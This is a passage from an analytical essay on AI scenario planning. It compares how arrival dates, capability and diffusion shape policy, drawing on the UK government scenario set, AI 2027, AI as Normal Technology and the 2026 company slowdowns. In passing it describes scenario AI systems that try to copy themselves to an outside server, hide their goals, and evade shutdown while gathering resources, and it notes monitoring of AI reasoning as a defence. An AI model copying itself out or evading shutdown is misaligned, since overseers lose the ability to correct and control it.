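If *p* is the probability of early arrival and the risk is the same at both dates, the reporting rule cuts risk by an average of 10% and the institute by 40% × (1 − *p*). The institute is better when

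0.4 × (1 − *p*) > 0.1, which means *p* < 0.75.

| Probability of early arrival | Average cut from the reporting rule | Average cut from the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (scenario fixed on early arrival) | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 4% |
| 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 0% (scenario fixed on late arrival) | 10% | 40% |

A team that uses only an early scenario will always choose the reporting rule, even if its members think early arrival has just a 25% chance and the institute would do three times as much good. Adding detail or inviting more experts won't help, because the assumed date determines the answer. A scenario fixed on late arrival is always biased towards the institute.

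If early arrival is more dangerous, as the leverage argument for early dates suggests, the threshold changes. If early arrival doubles the risk, the two policies are equally good when 0.1 × (1 + *p*) = 0.4 × (1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.6. The institute is still better unless the chance of early arrival is above 60%.

*Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, recommends avoiding such problems by choosing measures that work on any timeline, such as the halt to AI development that the campaign group PauseAI wants. This is good advice when such a measure is also the most effective. The reporting rule in the example works on any timeline but is the worse choice over most of the range. A reply to the post favours planning for a range of dates, as Toby Ord does, and that approach would lead to the better choice here.

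### What an early arrival would tell us

The example treats the date as unconnected to everything else, but learning that AI had arrived early would also tell people something about how it arrived. Redwood Research thinks that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a major algorithmic breakthrough, of a kind that happens about once a decade. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one in time. Early arrival then has a 40% chance with the breakthrough and a 2% chance without it. The overall probability is

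0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5.8%,

which is close to Redwood Research's 6%. The breakthrough accounts for 4 of those 5.8 points, so it would have happened in 69% of the worlds where AI arrives early. An author who assumes early arrival but leaves out the breakthrough, because it has only a 10% chance, is writing about the less likely kind of early world.

The two kinds of world call for different policies. Pavel and colleagues note that an unexpected breakthrough could sharply lower the resources needed for AGI and let many more actors build it. Export controls on chips would then be less useful. A company might also be able to keep a new algorithm secret, but would struggle to hide a huge data centre building programme.

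If Redwood Research is right, this is a problem for Hobbhahn's plan, which assumes no fundamental change in how AI works. After a breakthrough, developers might no longer be able to read an AI's reasoning. Hobbhahn expected existing methods to be enough to produce an AI in 2027 that could replace a top researcher, so the assumption is consistent with that forecast. Someone who thinks such a date requires a breakthrough would want a different plan.

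Politics can also be part of the reason for an early date. If AI arrives early because two governments are racing, a scenario with an early date and relaxed relations between them is hard to believe. The RAND exercise avoids this problem by making China's programme the cause of both the 12-month deadline and the crisis.

Karnofsky could reply that a nearcast is only a starting point, and that people can ask later how reality might differ. This defence is reasonable, particularly for dates only a year or two away. An unlikely scenario can also lead to the right advice. If monitoring an AI's actions is the best use of Magma's time with or without a breakthrough, leaving out the breakthrough does no harm.

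### Running the exercise at a second date

The simplest way to check whether the arrival date determines the result is to repeat the exercise with a later date. The second run should also change whatever would probably have changed by then, such as the number of companies able to build AGI. If the same policy works best in both runs, planners can adopt it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

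If the ranking changes, the two runs show how much the date matters. In the policy example, the institute gives no cut in the early run and a 40% cut in the late run, while the other policy gives 10% in both. The institute therefore has the larger expected cut as long as the probability of early arrival is below 75%. A group whose estimates of that probability range from 20% to 60% can agree on the institute without agreeing on a probability. The UK health department could do something similar with different levels of capability by testing its plans in Slow Burn, which is already in the set.

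Karnofsky also suggested repeating nearcasts as the years pass, to see how the recommendations change. Hobbhahn's plan, from about two and a half years later, suggests what this might reveal. Karnofsky assumed that people could tell very little about what was happening inside an AI. By 2025 the most advanced models were writing out much of their reasoning, and Hobbhahn made monitoring it the preferred defence. Hobbhahn also allowed no more than three months for safety, compared with Karnofsky's 6 to 24, but this was a deliberately harsher assumption, not a response to events in the meantime. Anyone repeating an exercise should change such assumptions one at a time, or they won't know which change altered the advice.

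## Capability as the factor that sets the others

A scenario set with a fixed arrival date holds capability constant and varies other factors. A set that also varies capability can treat it as one axis among several, with any level of capability combined with any score on the others, or as the first division, with the other factors varying within each level of capability.

The UK set uses both arrangements. The Government Office for Science scored capability on the same five-point scale as the other five uncertainties and gave it no extra weight. But the team then grouped the five finished scenarios into three capability trajectories and let the other uncertainties vary within them. Capability is also the only uncertainty with its own annex, which sets out the three trajectories for policy teams that want only that part.

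In the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In the middle one it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest it outperforms experts at virtually all. The table gives four of the six scores. A higher security score means AI more often acts as intended and malicious use does less damage.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Security |
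|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### What rises with capability

Labour displacement follows capability most closely. It averages 2 in the slowed pair and 3 in the continued pair, and reaches 5 in Take-Off. The pairs overlap, though, because Open Frontier has more displacement than Augmented Growth, whose AI is much stronger. Adoption averages 2 in the slowed pair and 4.5 in the continued pair, but drops slightly to 4 in Take-Off, possibly because the American government controls the best systems in that scenario and the public gets AI about six months behind them.

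Security does not consistently rise or fall with capability. The safest scenario, Augmented Growth, is one capability trajectory away from the least safe, Take-Off. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead developers and governments to work seriously on safety. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the country is in an arms race and the people in charge dismiss the concern.

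Economic growth doesn't follow capability either. Augmented Growth has a boom. Transformation Economy has the same capability score, but unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all of the expected gains.

The team chose the five scenarios in the table because they were coherent and contrasted with one another. The correlation of 0.67 between capability and adoption reflects that choice and is not evidence that stronger AI spreads further. Adding a sixth scenario, with a capability of 5 and an adoption of 1, would have lowered the correlation to 0.13 without any new evidence about AI.

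The Government Office for Science states the assumption behind the pattern, which is that higher capability will generally bring higher adoption because more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. It adds that adoption of strong AI could still be low if few people had access to it, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers stayed high. Fewer people might then lose their jobs, even though AI could do the work. It also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

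### The combinations left out

For a capability score of 5, the other five scores can combine in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways, and the UK set describes one of them. Many of the rest make no sense, but several would be useful:

- Strong AI with low adoption, in which the law or public distrust keeps it out of most workplaces.
- Strong AI with high security, in which developers have solved the main technical problems.
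- Strong AI with close international cooperation.
- Weak AI with very high labour displacement, in which firms replace staff with AI that does the job badly.

The absence of the first combination is the hardest to defend, because the set's own caveat describes it. A ministry deciding how much to spend on retraining would want to compare this combination with Take-Off, where AI is just as capable but unemployment is above recession levels.

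The team may have had trouble finding a reason for low adoption because it excluded the most obvious one, government intervention. The scenarios contain no intervention by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test policies. The evidence annex goes further and assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash has held back adoption.

But the team made exceptions to its general rules when a scenario's story required them. The same annex suggests that insecure AI will probably get less autonomy and therefore displace fewer workers. Take-Off, however, has the lowest security score and the highest displacement, because the AI hides its goals and people trust it when they shouldn't. A scenario with strong AI and low adoption would need only a similar explanation, such as insurers refusing to cover decisions that no person has checked.

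### Why capability might come first

The best reason to divide a set by capability is that capability limits several of the other factors. Firms can automate only the jobs that AI can do, and they may choose not to automate some of those. AI can't help criminals with an attack beyond its abilities. An AI that can't plan around its overseers is unlikely to escape them, even if they are careless.

A simplified calculation makes the limit clearer. Suppose that

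share of work automated = share AI can do × share of that work people hand over.

If AI can do 20% of all work and people hand over 90% of that, AI does 18% of all work. If AI can do 80% and people hand over 25% of that, AI does 20%. The two economies look alike at first, but in the weak-AI economy, no change in law or custom could raise automation above 20%. In the strong-AI economy, handing over 90% would raise it to 72%, which could happen quickly if one large firm showed that doing so was profitable. Anyone assessing how bad things could get should therefore ask about capability first.

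The UK has another reason to treat capability as given. According to the Government Office for Science, only American and Chinese developers have the money, staff and infrastructure to reach AGI within five years. A British health department can influence how hospitals use AI but has little influence over how capable the most advanced AI is. Treating capability as given would make less sense in a scenario set written for the US or Chinese government.

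The argument that capability sets the other factors is weaker for security than for jobs. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score, yet its AI can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. If that can happen at the lowest score, limited capability doesn't prevent much of the danger. Slow Burn has equally capable AI and is much safer, mainly because defences keep up with attacks.

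Putting capability first can also make institutions look passive, as if AI reached a certain level by itself and everyone else then coped with the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a similar view of AI risk, that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk of misuse depends on the safeguards that developers build and test, and the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

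The calculation also supports this objection, because halving the share of work that people hand over to AI has the same effect as halving the share that AI can do. People who think that adoption and institutions set the speed of change would start with the share that people hand over.

Even in the UK set, capability sometimes depends on other factors. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows because conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. The scenario's low capability score is therefore partly a result of poor international relations, although the set's structure suggests that capability comes first.

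### What feeds back into pace

Money is one of the main things that capability both affects and depends on. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so developers need investors or customers who will pay for them. In Slow Burn, markets fall in 2028 and have mostly recovered two years later, but the leading developers now put more effort into building infrastructure and selling existing models than into improving their software. A fall in investment can therefore slow capability progress even after markets have mostly recovered.

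Adoption brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and research. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. Its model uses this relationship only to estimate capability milestones from revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the model takes growth in computing power from separate inputs, which nobody had updated since December 2025. One forecaster had become more optimistic about AI spending since then. A boom in sales could therefore speed up real progress without affecting the forecast until someone revises those inputs.

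AI can also speed up its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. The UK set includes this feedback in the capability score. AI speeds up AI research in the slowed trajectory, automates much of it with diminishing returns in the continued one, and sets off rapid self-improvement in Take-Off. Readers can't vary the strength of the feedback separately, so they can't use the set to explore a future where AI is good at most jobs but poor at improving itself.

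These three kinds of feedback usually reinforce the current trend. Fast progress attracts money and better AI researchers, and slow progress drives investors away. Policy can do the opposite, because alarming progress gives people a reason to slow it down.

### Letting an agreement set the pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the clearest example of policy determining capability. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years.

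The plan starts with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips and tracking down about 98.5% of the existing ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. They move these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, then agree on a maximum capability level and raise it at the same time in both countries. Companies keep training AI below that limit and, as Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, share everything about it except the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

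In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit at about the TED-AI level. They use large numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment, and can extend the pause if it remains unsolved.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discusses a world in which the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Most people living through this wouldn't call it slow. Countries agree to cap growth at 100% a year, and they need a shared cap because unequal growth would upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9 in ten years.

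On the UK scales, this world would score at or near the top for capability and labour displacement, and also for security and cooperation if the plan worked. No UK scenario combines those scores. The UK set stops in 2030, but its method would allow a similar scenario for a later year.

There are also reasons not to make the delay longer. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Someone with the missing 1.5% of chips might be able to build a dangerous military AI in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, training such an AI could eventually take no more than a university's computers, which inspectors would struggle to find. The length of the delay therefore depends on both how long safety research takes and how long the agreement can last.

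Delaying superintelligence could also make the later takeoff faster. Chip factories keep working during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the two countries could resume their race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The plan tries to prevent this by letting each side disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. A scenario without such a provision would miss one of the main dangers of delay if it changed only the arrival date.

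The AI Futures Project gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. That probability is separate from its forecasts of arrival dates, which assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The group adopted this assumption in August 2026 after noticing that its documents implied some allowance for slowdowns, while several of its forecasters made none. It thought a forecast of what is technically possible would be more informative than one that also guessed how much governments might intervene.

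The rule gives policymakers a baseline for measuring the effect of a slowdown. But readers who take the forecast as a prediction of when AI will actually arrive will tend to expect it too early. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of being technically possible by the end of 2028. If there is a 20% chance that people prevent it, the probability that it arrives by then is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. People are also more likely to intervene when progress is fast. If the chance of intervention is 30% in the cases where the milestone is technically possible, the probability falls to 35%.

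### The company slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without a treaty. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

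By then, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as Axios reported on August 18. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

Anthropic's slowdown was longer but narrower. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reported that the delay would continue if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January.

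Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

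The figure is so small mainly because research continues while the training run waits. Staff and AI agents can still look for better methods and use them when the run starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would use the time and chips for that model's later training stages. That would shorten the delay further, though there is no evidence that it happened.

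Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, starting its next model six weeks late could halve that lead at the next release. Lifland's estimate concerns when AI reaches a dangerous level, possibly several models later, and by then Anthropic may have made up most of the lost weeks.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gave estimates for earlier milestones.

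| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months |

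A waiting period has more effect than a single late training run because it applies to every new AI model and slows each round of the feedback between AI and AI research. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's 60–90-day estimates also assume, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the figures come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

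None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September, let alone the ten years in *AI 2040*. One reason, according to the employees' statement, is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. How much this matters depends on how long safety work would take. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If safety work needed only a few extra months, the United States could slow down by itself and still be ahead. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

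An author can still divide a set first by capability and allow for these influences by explaining the speed of each branch. For example, AI might be at the same level in 2032 in a world that has run out of good research ideas and in one where two governments are enforcing a limit. A planner in the first world should watch for a scientific breakthrough, while in the second a change of president could restart the race within weeks, with far more chips than before.

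## Diffusion as the factor that sets the speed of change

A scenario set divided by capability treats the spread of AI as a result of how good AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of change depends on how fast AI spreads. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities keep rising quickly, because firms, professions and laws change slowly. They still expect AI to matter, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a review of the debate about AI and jobs for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil calls them "the patient", in contrast to "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade.

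### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliable AI, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
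| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time people need to learn a new tool |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, norms and laws |

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure only the first stage. Adaptation usually takes longest because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change, as Narayanan explained in an interview with O'Reilly.

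Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a usable product takes two more, early adoption takes five, and adaptation takes 20, so the full effect arrives after 29 years. Halving the time for the method would save one year, while halving the time for adaptation would save ten. In practice the stages overlap because users' experience shapes the next product, so the total is only a rough guide. Still, the example shows how a laboratory breakthrough could have little effect on when most people notice a difference.

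The second stage can be slow even when the method is excellent. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, surpassed every human chess player after hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe enough for real roads before they could collect more data.

High stakes also slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. One exception, a tool for predicting sepsis, shows why people are cautious. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted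 the infection.

Counting users can hide how little people use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites another low figure as evidence of slow diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But use rose sharply after OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to thinking automatically, which shows that a change in product design can remove some delays almost overnight.

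### Steam, electricity and the factory floor

The historical case for slow diffusion rests on earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across most of the economy). The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's gains came only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). Industries that used steam were at first too small to raise total output much. If such industries made up 2% of the economy and became 50% more productive, total output would rise by only 1%.

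Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example more than any other technology. The economist Paul David studied it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes David's paper as an attempt to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in 1882, but electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and puts the delay at nearly half a century.

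A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Managers had to learn by experiment how to run such a factory, and they needed workers with different training.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to competition between countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies the book as an influence on Narayanan and Kapoor. Ding argues that countries rose by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, even if another country led the newest sector. In the late 19th century, Germany dominated the chemical industry, but the United States spread machine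 tools through more of its manufacturing and became the leading economy. On this view, which country builds AGI first in a scenario may matter less than which one spreads AI through more of its industries.

These cases can't establish how many years AI will take to spread. To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and often a new building, whereas a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They doubt the effect is larger, because the slow part of electrification was reorganising the work, which AI adoption still requires.

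### Scenario sets built around diffusion

A scenario author who thinks diffusion sets the speed of change would vary the speed of diffusion first. The table shows the year in which half of all large firms rely on AI at some advanced level, depending on when AI first reaches that level and how long firms then take to adopt it.

| AI reaches the level in | Firms take 5 years | Firms take 15 years | Firms take 40 years |
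|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

Delaying the capability by five years moves each date by five years, but going from the fastest diffusion to the slowest moves it by 35 years. Someone whose uncertainty spans these ranges would learn more from three diffusion branches than from three capability branches. This advantage disappears if the capability's arrival date is also uncertain by several decades, as it is in many forecasts.

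A scenario set in which diffusion sets the speed of change could use the same capability curve in every scenario and branch on events such as court rulings on whether the developer or the user is liable for an AI system's mistakes. Its milestones would be social, such as the year AI is involved in a quarter of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not written a dated scenario. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures and that dated scenarios make sense only to those who expect superintelligence. They seem to dismiss such scenarios too quickly. A scenario set with several branches can show how different choices lead to different futures, and a ministry still has to plan for 2035.

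The UK's two slow-progress scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, come closest to this comparison because they share a capability score. Wider adoption in Open Frontier brings modest economic gains, compared with minimal ones in Slow Burn. The Government Office for Science based capability on the most advanced general-purpose systems but also considered cheaper and more specialised models when it assessed adoption, so AI can have much more effect on the economy even when the most advanced systems barely improve.

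The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, because access to models and security also differ between the two scenarios. Isolating it would require a third scenario in which cheap, open models are available but employers are slow to use them.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the speed of AI progress and workers' preparedness as separate axes for its scenarios.

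| | Most workers are prepared | Few workers are prepared |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances exponentially | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| AI advances incrementally | The Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

This lets a labour ministry see what training could change at each speed of progress. But readiness and diffusion can move in opposite directions. In The Age of Displacement, firms that can't find workers with the right skills have more reason to automate, so a poorly prepared workforce goes with rapid adoption. A country could also have well-trained workers but laws that keep AI out of most hospitals.

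### How GATE links capability to output

Economic models can connect the two sides with equations. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) works as a loop. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and investors put some of that output into more chips, research and ordinary capital such as buildings.

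A few assumptions largely determine the result. The amount of effective compute needed to automate every task sets the date of full automation. How far ahead investors see and how costly it is to expand quickly affect how steeply spending rises. The value of partial automation depends on how well some tasks can substitute for others and on whether workers can move between them.

A simplified economy, much cruder than GATE, shows how much that last group matters. In this economy, producing anything takes equal amounts of ten tasks, no task can replace another, and a tenth of the workforce does each. If AI takes over five tasks at almost no cost and the displaced workers move to the other five, those tasks have twice as many workers and output doubles. If AI takes over nine tasks and everyone moves to the tenth, output rises tenfold. But if nobody can move, the same AI capabilities leave the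 displaced workers unemployed and output unchanged, because the remaining tasks still limit production.

GATE makes very rapid investment expensive, but it has no separate stage in which a hospital rewrites its procedures or a court settles who is liable. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view should therefore treat GATE's dates as the earliest at which the effects could appear.

### From lines of code to finished software

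Software engineering is the best current test of how quickly AI diffuses, because AI is unusually good at it, programmers adopted AI early, and few regulations restrict its use. If diffusion is slow even there, it will probably be slower in medicine or law.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that AI doubles output by lowering quality. But splitting work into smaller changes would also have helped the developers meet their target.

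Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggests that AI's effect on software gets smaller at each step from writing code to something people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) appears to describe the same research, and gives an eightfold increase in lines of code across 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

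Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, then write the code, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has shortened the middle step and left the other two mostly unchanged. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding.

We can check whether these numbers fit together. If writing code takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

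1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *k* = 8, a speed-up of 1.3 requires *s* to be about 26%. If coding activity is the better measure, *k* is 2.8 and *s* is about 36%. Both shares fall within the range the earlier studies found. The calculation is rough, because eight times as many lines doesn't mean writing them was eight times faster, and releases vary in size.

By the same formula, instant and perfect coding would raise the gain in releases only from 30% to 36% in the first case, and to 56% in the second. But if AI also doubled the speed of deciding and delivering, the first case would reach about 2.5 times the original rate. The future of the profession therefore depends less on how well AI writes code than on whether it can help with the other two layers. Narayanan and Kapoor think those layers will be hard to automate, because people move on to harder decisions as they delegate easier ones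 to AI, and a company can choose to keep a person accountable however good the AI becomes.

So far, employment figures mostly support them. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, only one company had said it did, and its 46 job cuts were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 in the period. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies fill in the form themselves and it doesn't record decisions not to hire.

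One survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite fits their four stages poorly. Among more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Employers can evidently cut jobs before the technology has spread, so a scenario in which layoffs start only after adoption would put these cuts in the wrong order.

### The reply that a few users are enough

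The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the team behind *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

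Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. This figure and one for doctors who have tried a tool for some clinical decision could both be accurate, because they measure different kinds of use. An author who bases an adoption curve on either figure has to say what counts as use.

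The reply's more important point is that *AI 2027* needs only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI. AI companies are skilled users with few regulators, so they can use a new model for AI research immediately. Once they had superintelligence, it could help remove barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories would be harder to convert, but doesn't consider this insurmountable.

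Capable agents might also speed up their own adoption. People can instruct AI in ordinary language, so an employer can fit it into existing work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI should always need decades of data, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a company's unwritten rules without a long development programme.

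Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI come from outside the technology, so better technical design can't remove them. An AI might learn a hospital's routines in a week, but the hospital would still need someone to accept responsibility when the AI made a mistake. They also doubt that a company could build superintelligence in isolation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the research lab in *AI 2027* with a process in which each advance depends on lessons from real use.

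This answer is strong for hospitals and weaker for AI companies. Much AI research is software work that a company can test on its own computers, with no patient or regulator involved. In the 2026 AI as Normal Technology keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. The guide admits that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it keeps improving its own successors. Some of the external limits are also choices. A society can insist that people stay accountable, but a government in an arms race might decide that this is too risky for its military.

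*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Supporters and critics of the continuity view both expect small effects at this stage, so the slow diffusion and small effects seen so far are poor evidence for either side.

Harm can also spread much faster than benefits. In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They estimated that widely available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. A scenario set with one diffusion axis would therefore mislead readers if it delayed cyberattacks along with productivity gains. Attacks need their own timetable, which depends on how quickly defenders at places like schools, hospitals and power companies can prepare.

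### Where the two sides agree

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some members of the two groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI". They use this term for systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually switch to others, and automating one part of AI research leaves another as the bottleneck. Both sides also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

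They thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029. The *AI 2027* team only narrowly agreed with this, since its members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

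The remaining dispute is about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three think it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. All five believe that a rapid, secret improvement in capabilities would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although only one side expects it.

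It would therefore be hard to distinguish the two views with a scenario set that ends in 2028, even one that described adoption carefully. The five have been working on measures that might distinguish them earlier. One candidate, already available in the software data, is the growth of releases compared with the growth of lines of code. If releases began to rise as quickly, AI would be getting past the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last, in the industry most closely tied to AI research.

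## Checking dated scenarios against events

Readers can start checking a scenario set against events without waiting until 2030. By December 2026, *AI 2027* was 20 months old, and 14 months had passed since October 2025, when the OECD's figures start. *AI 2027* is the easiest to check because almost everything in it has a date.

### Relative pace

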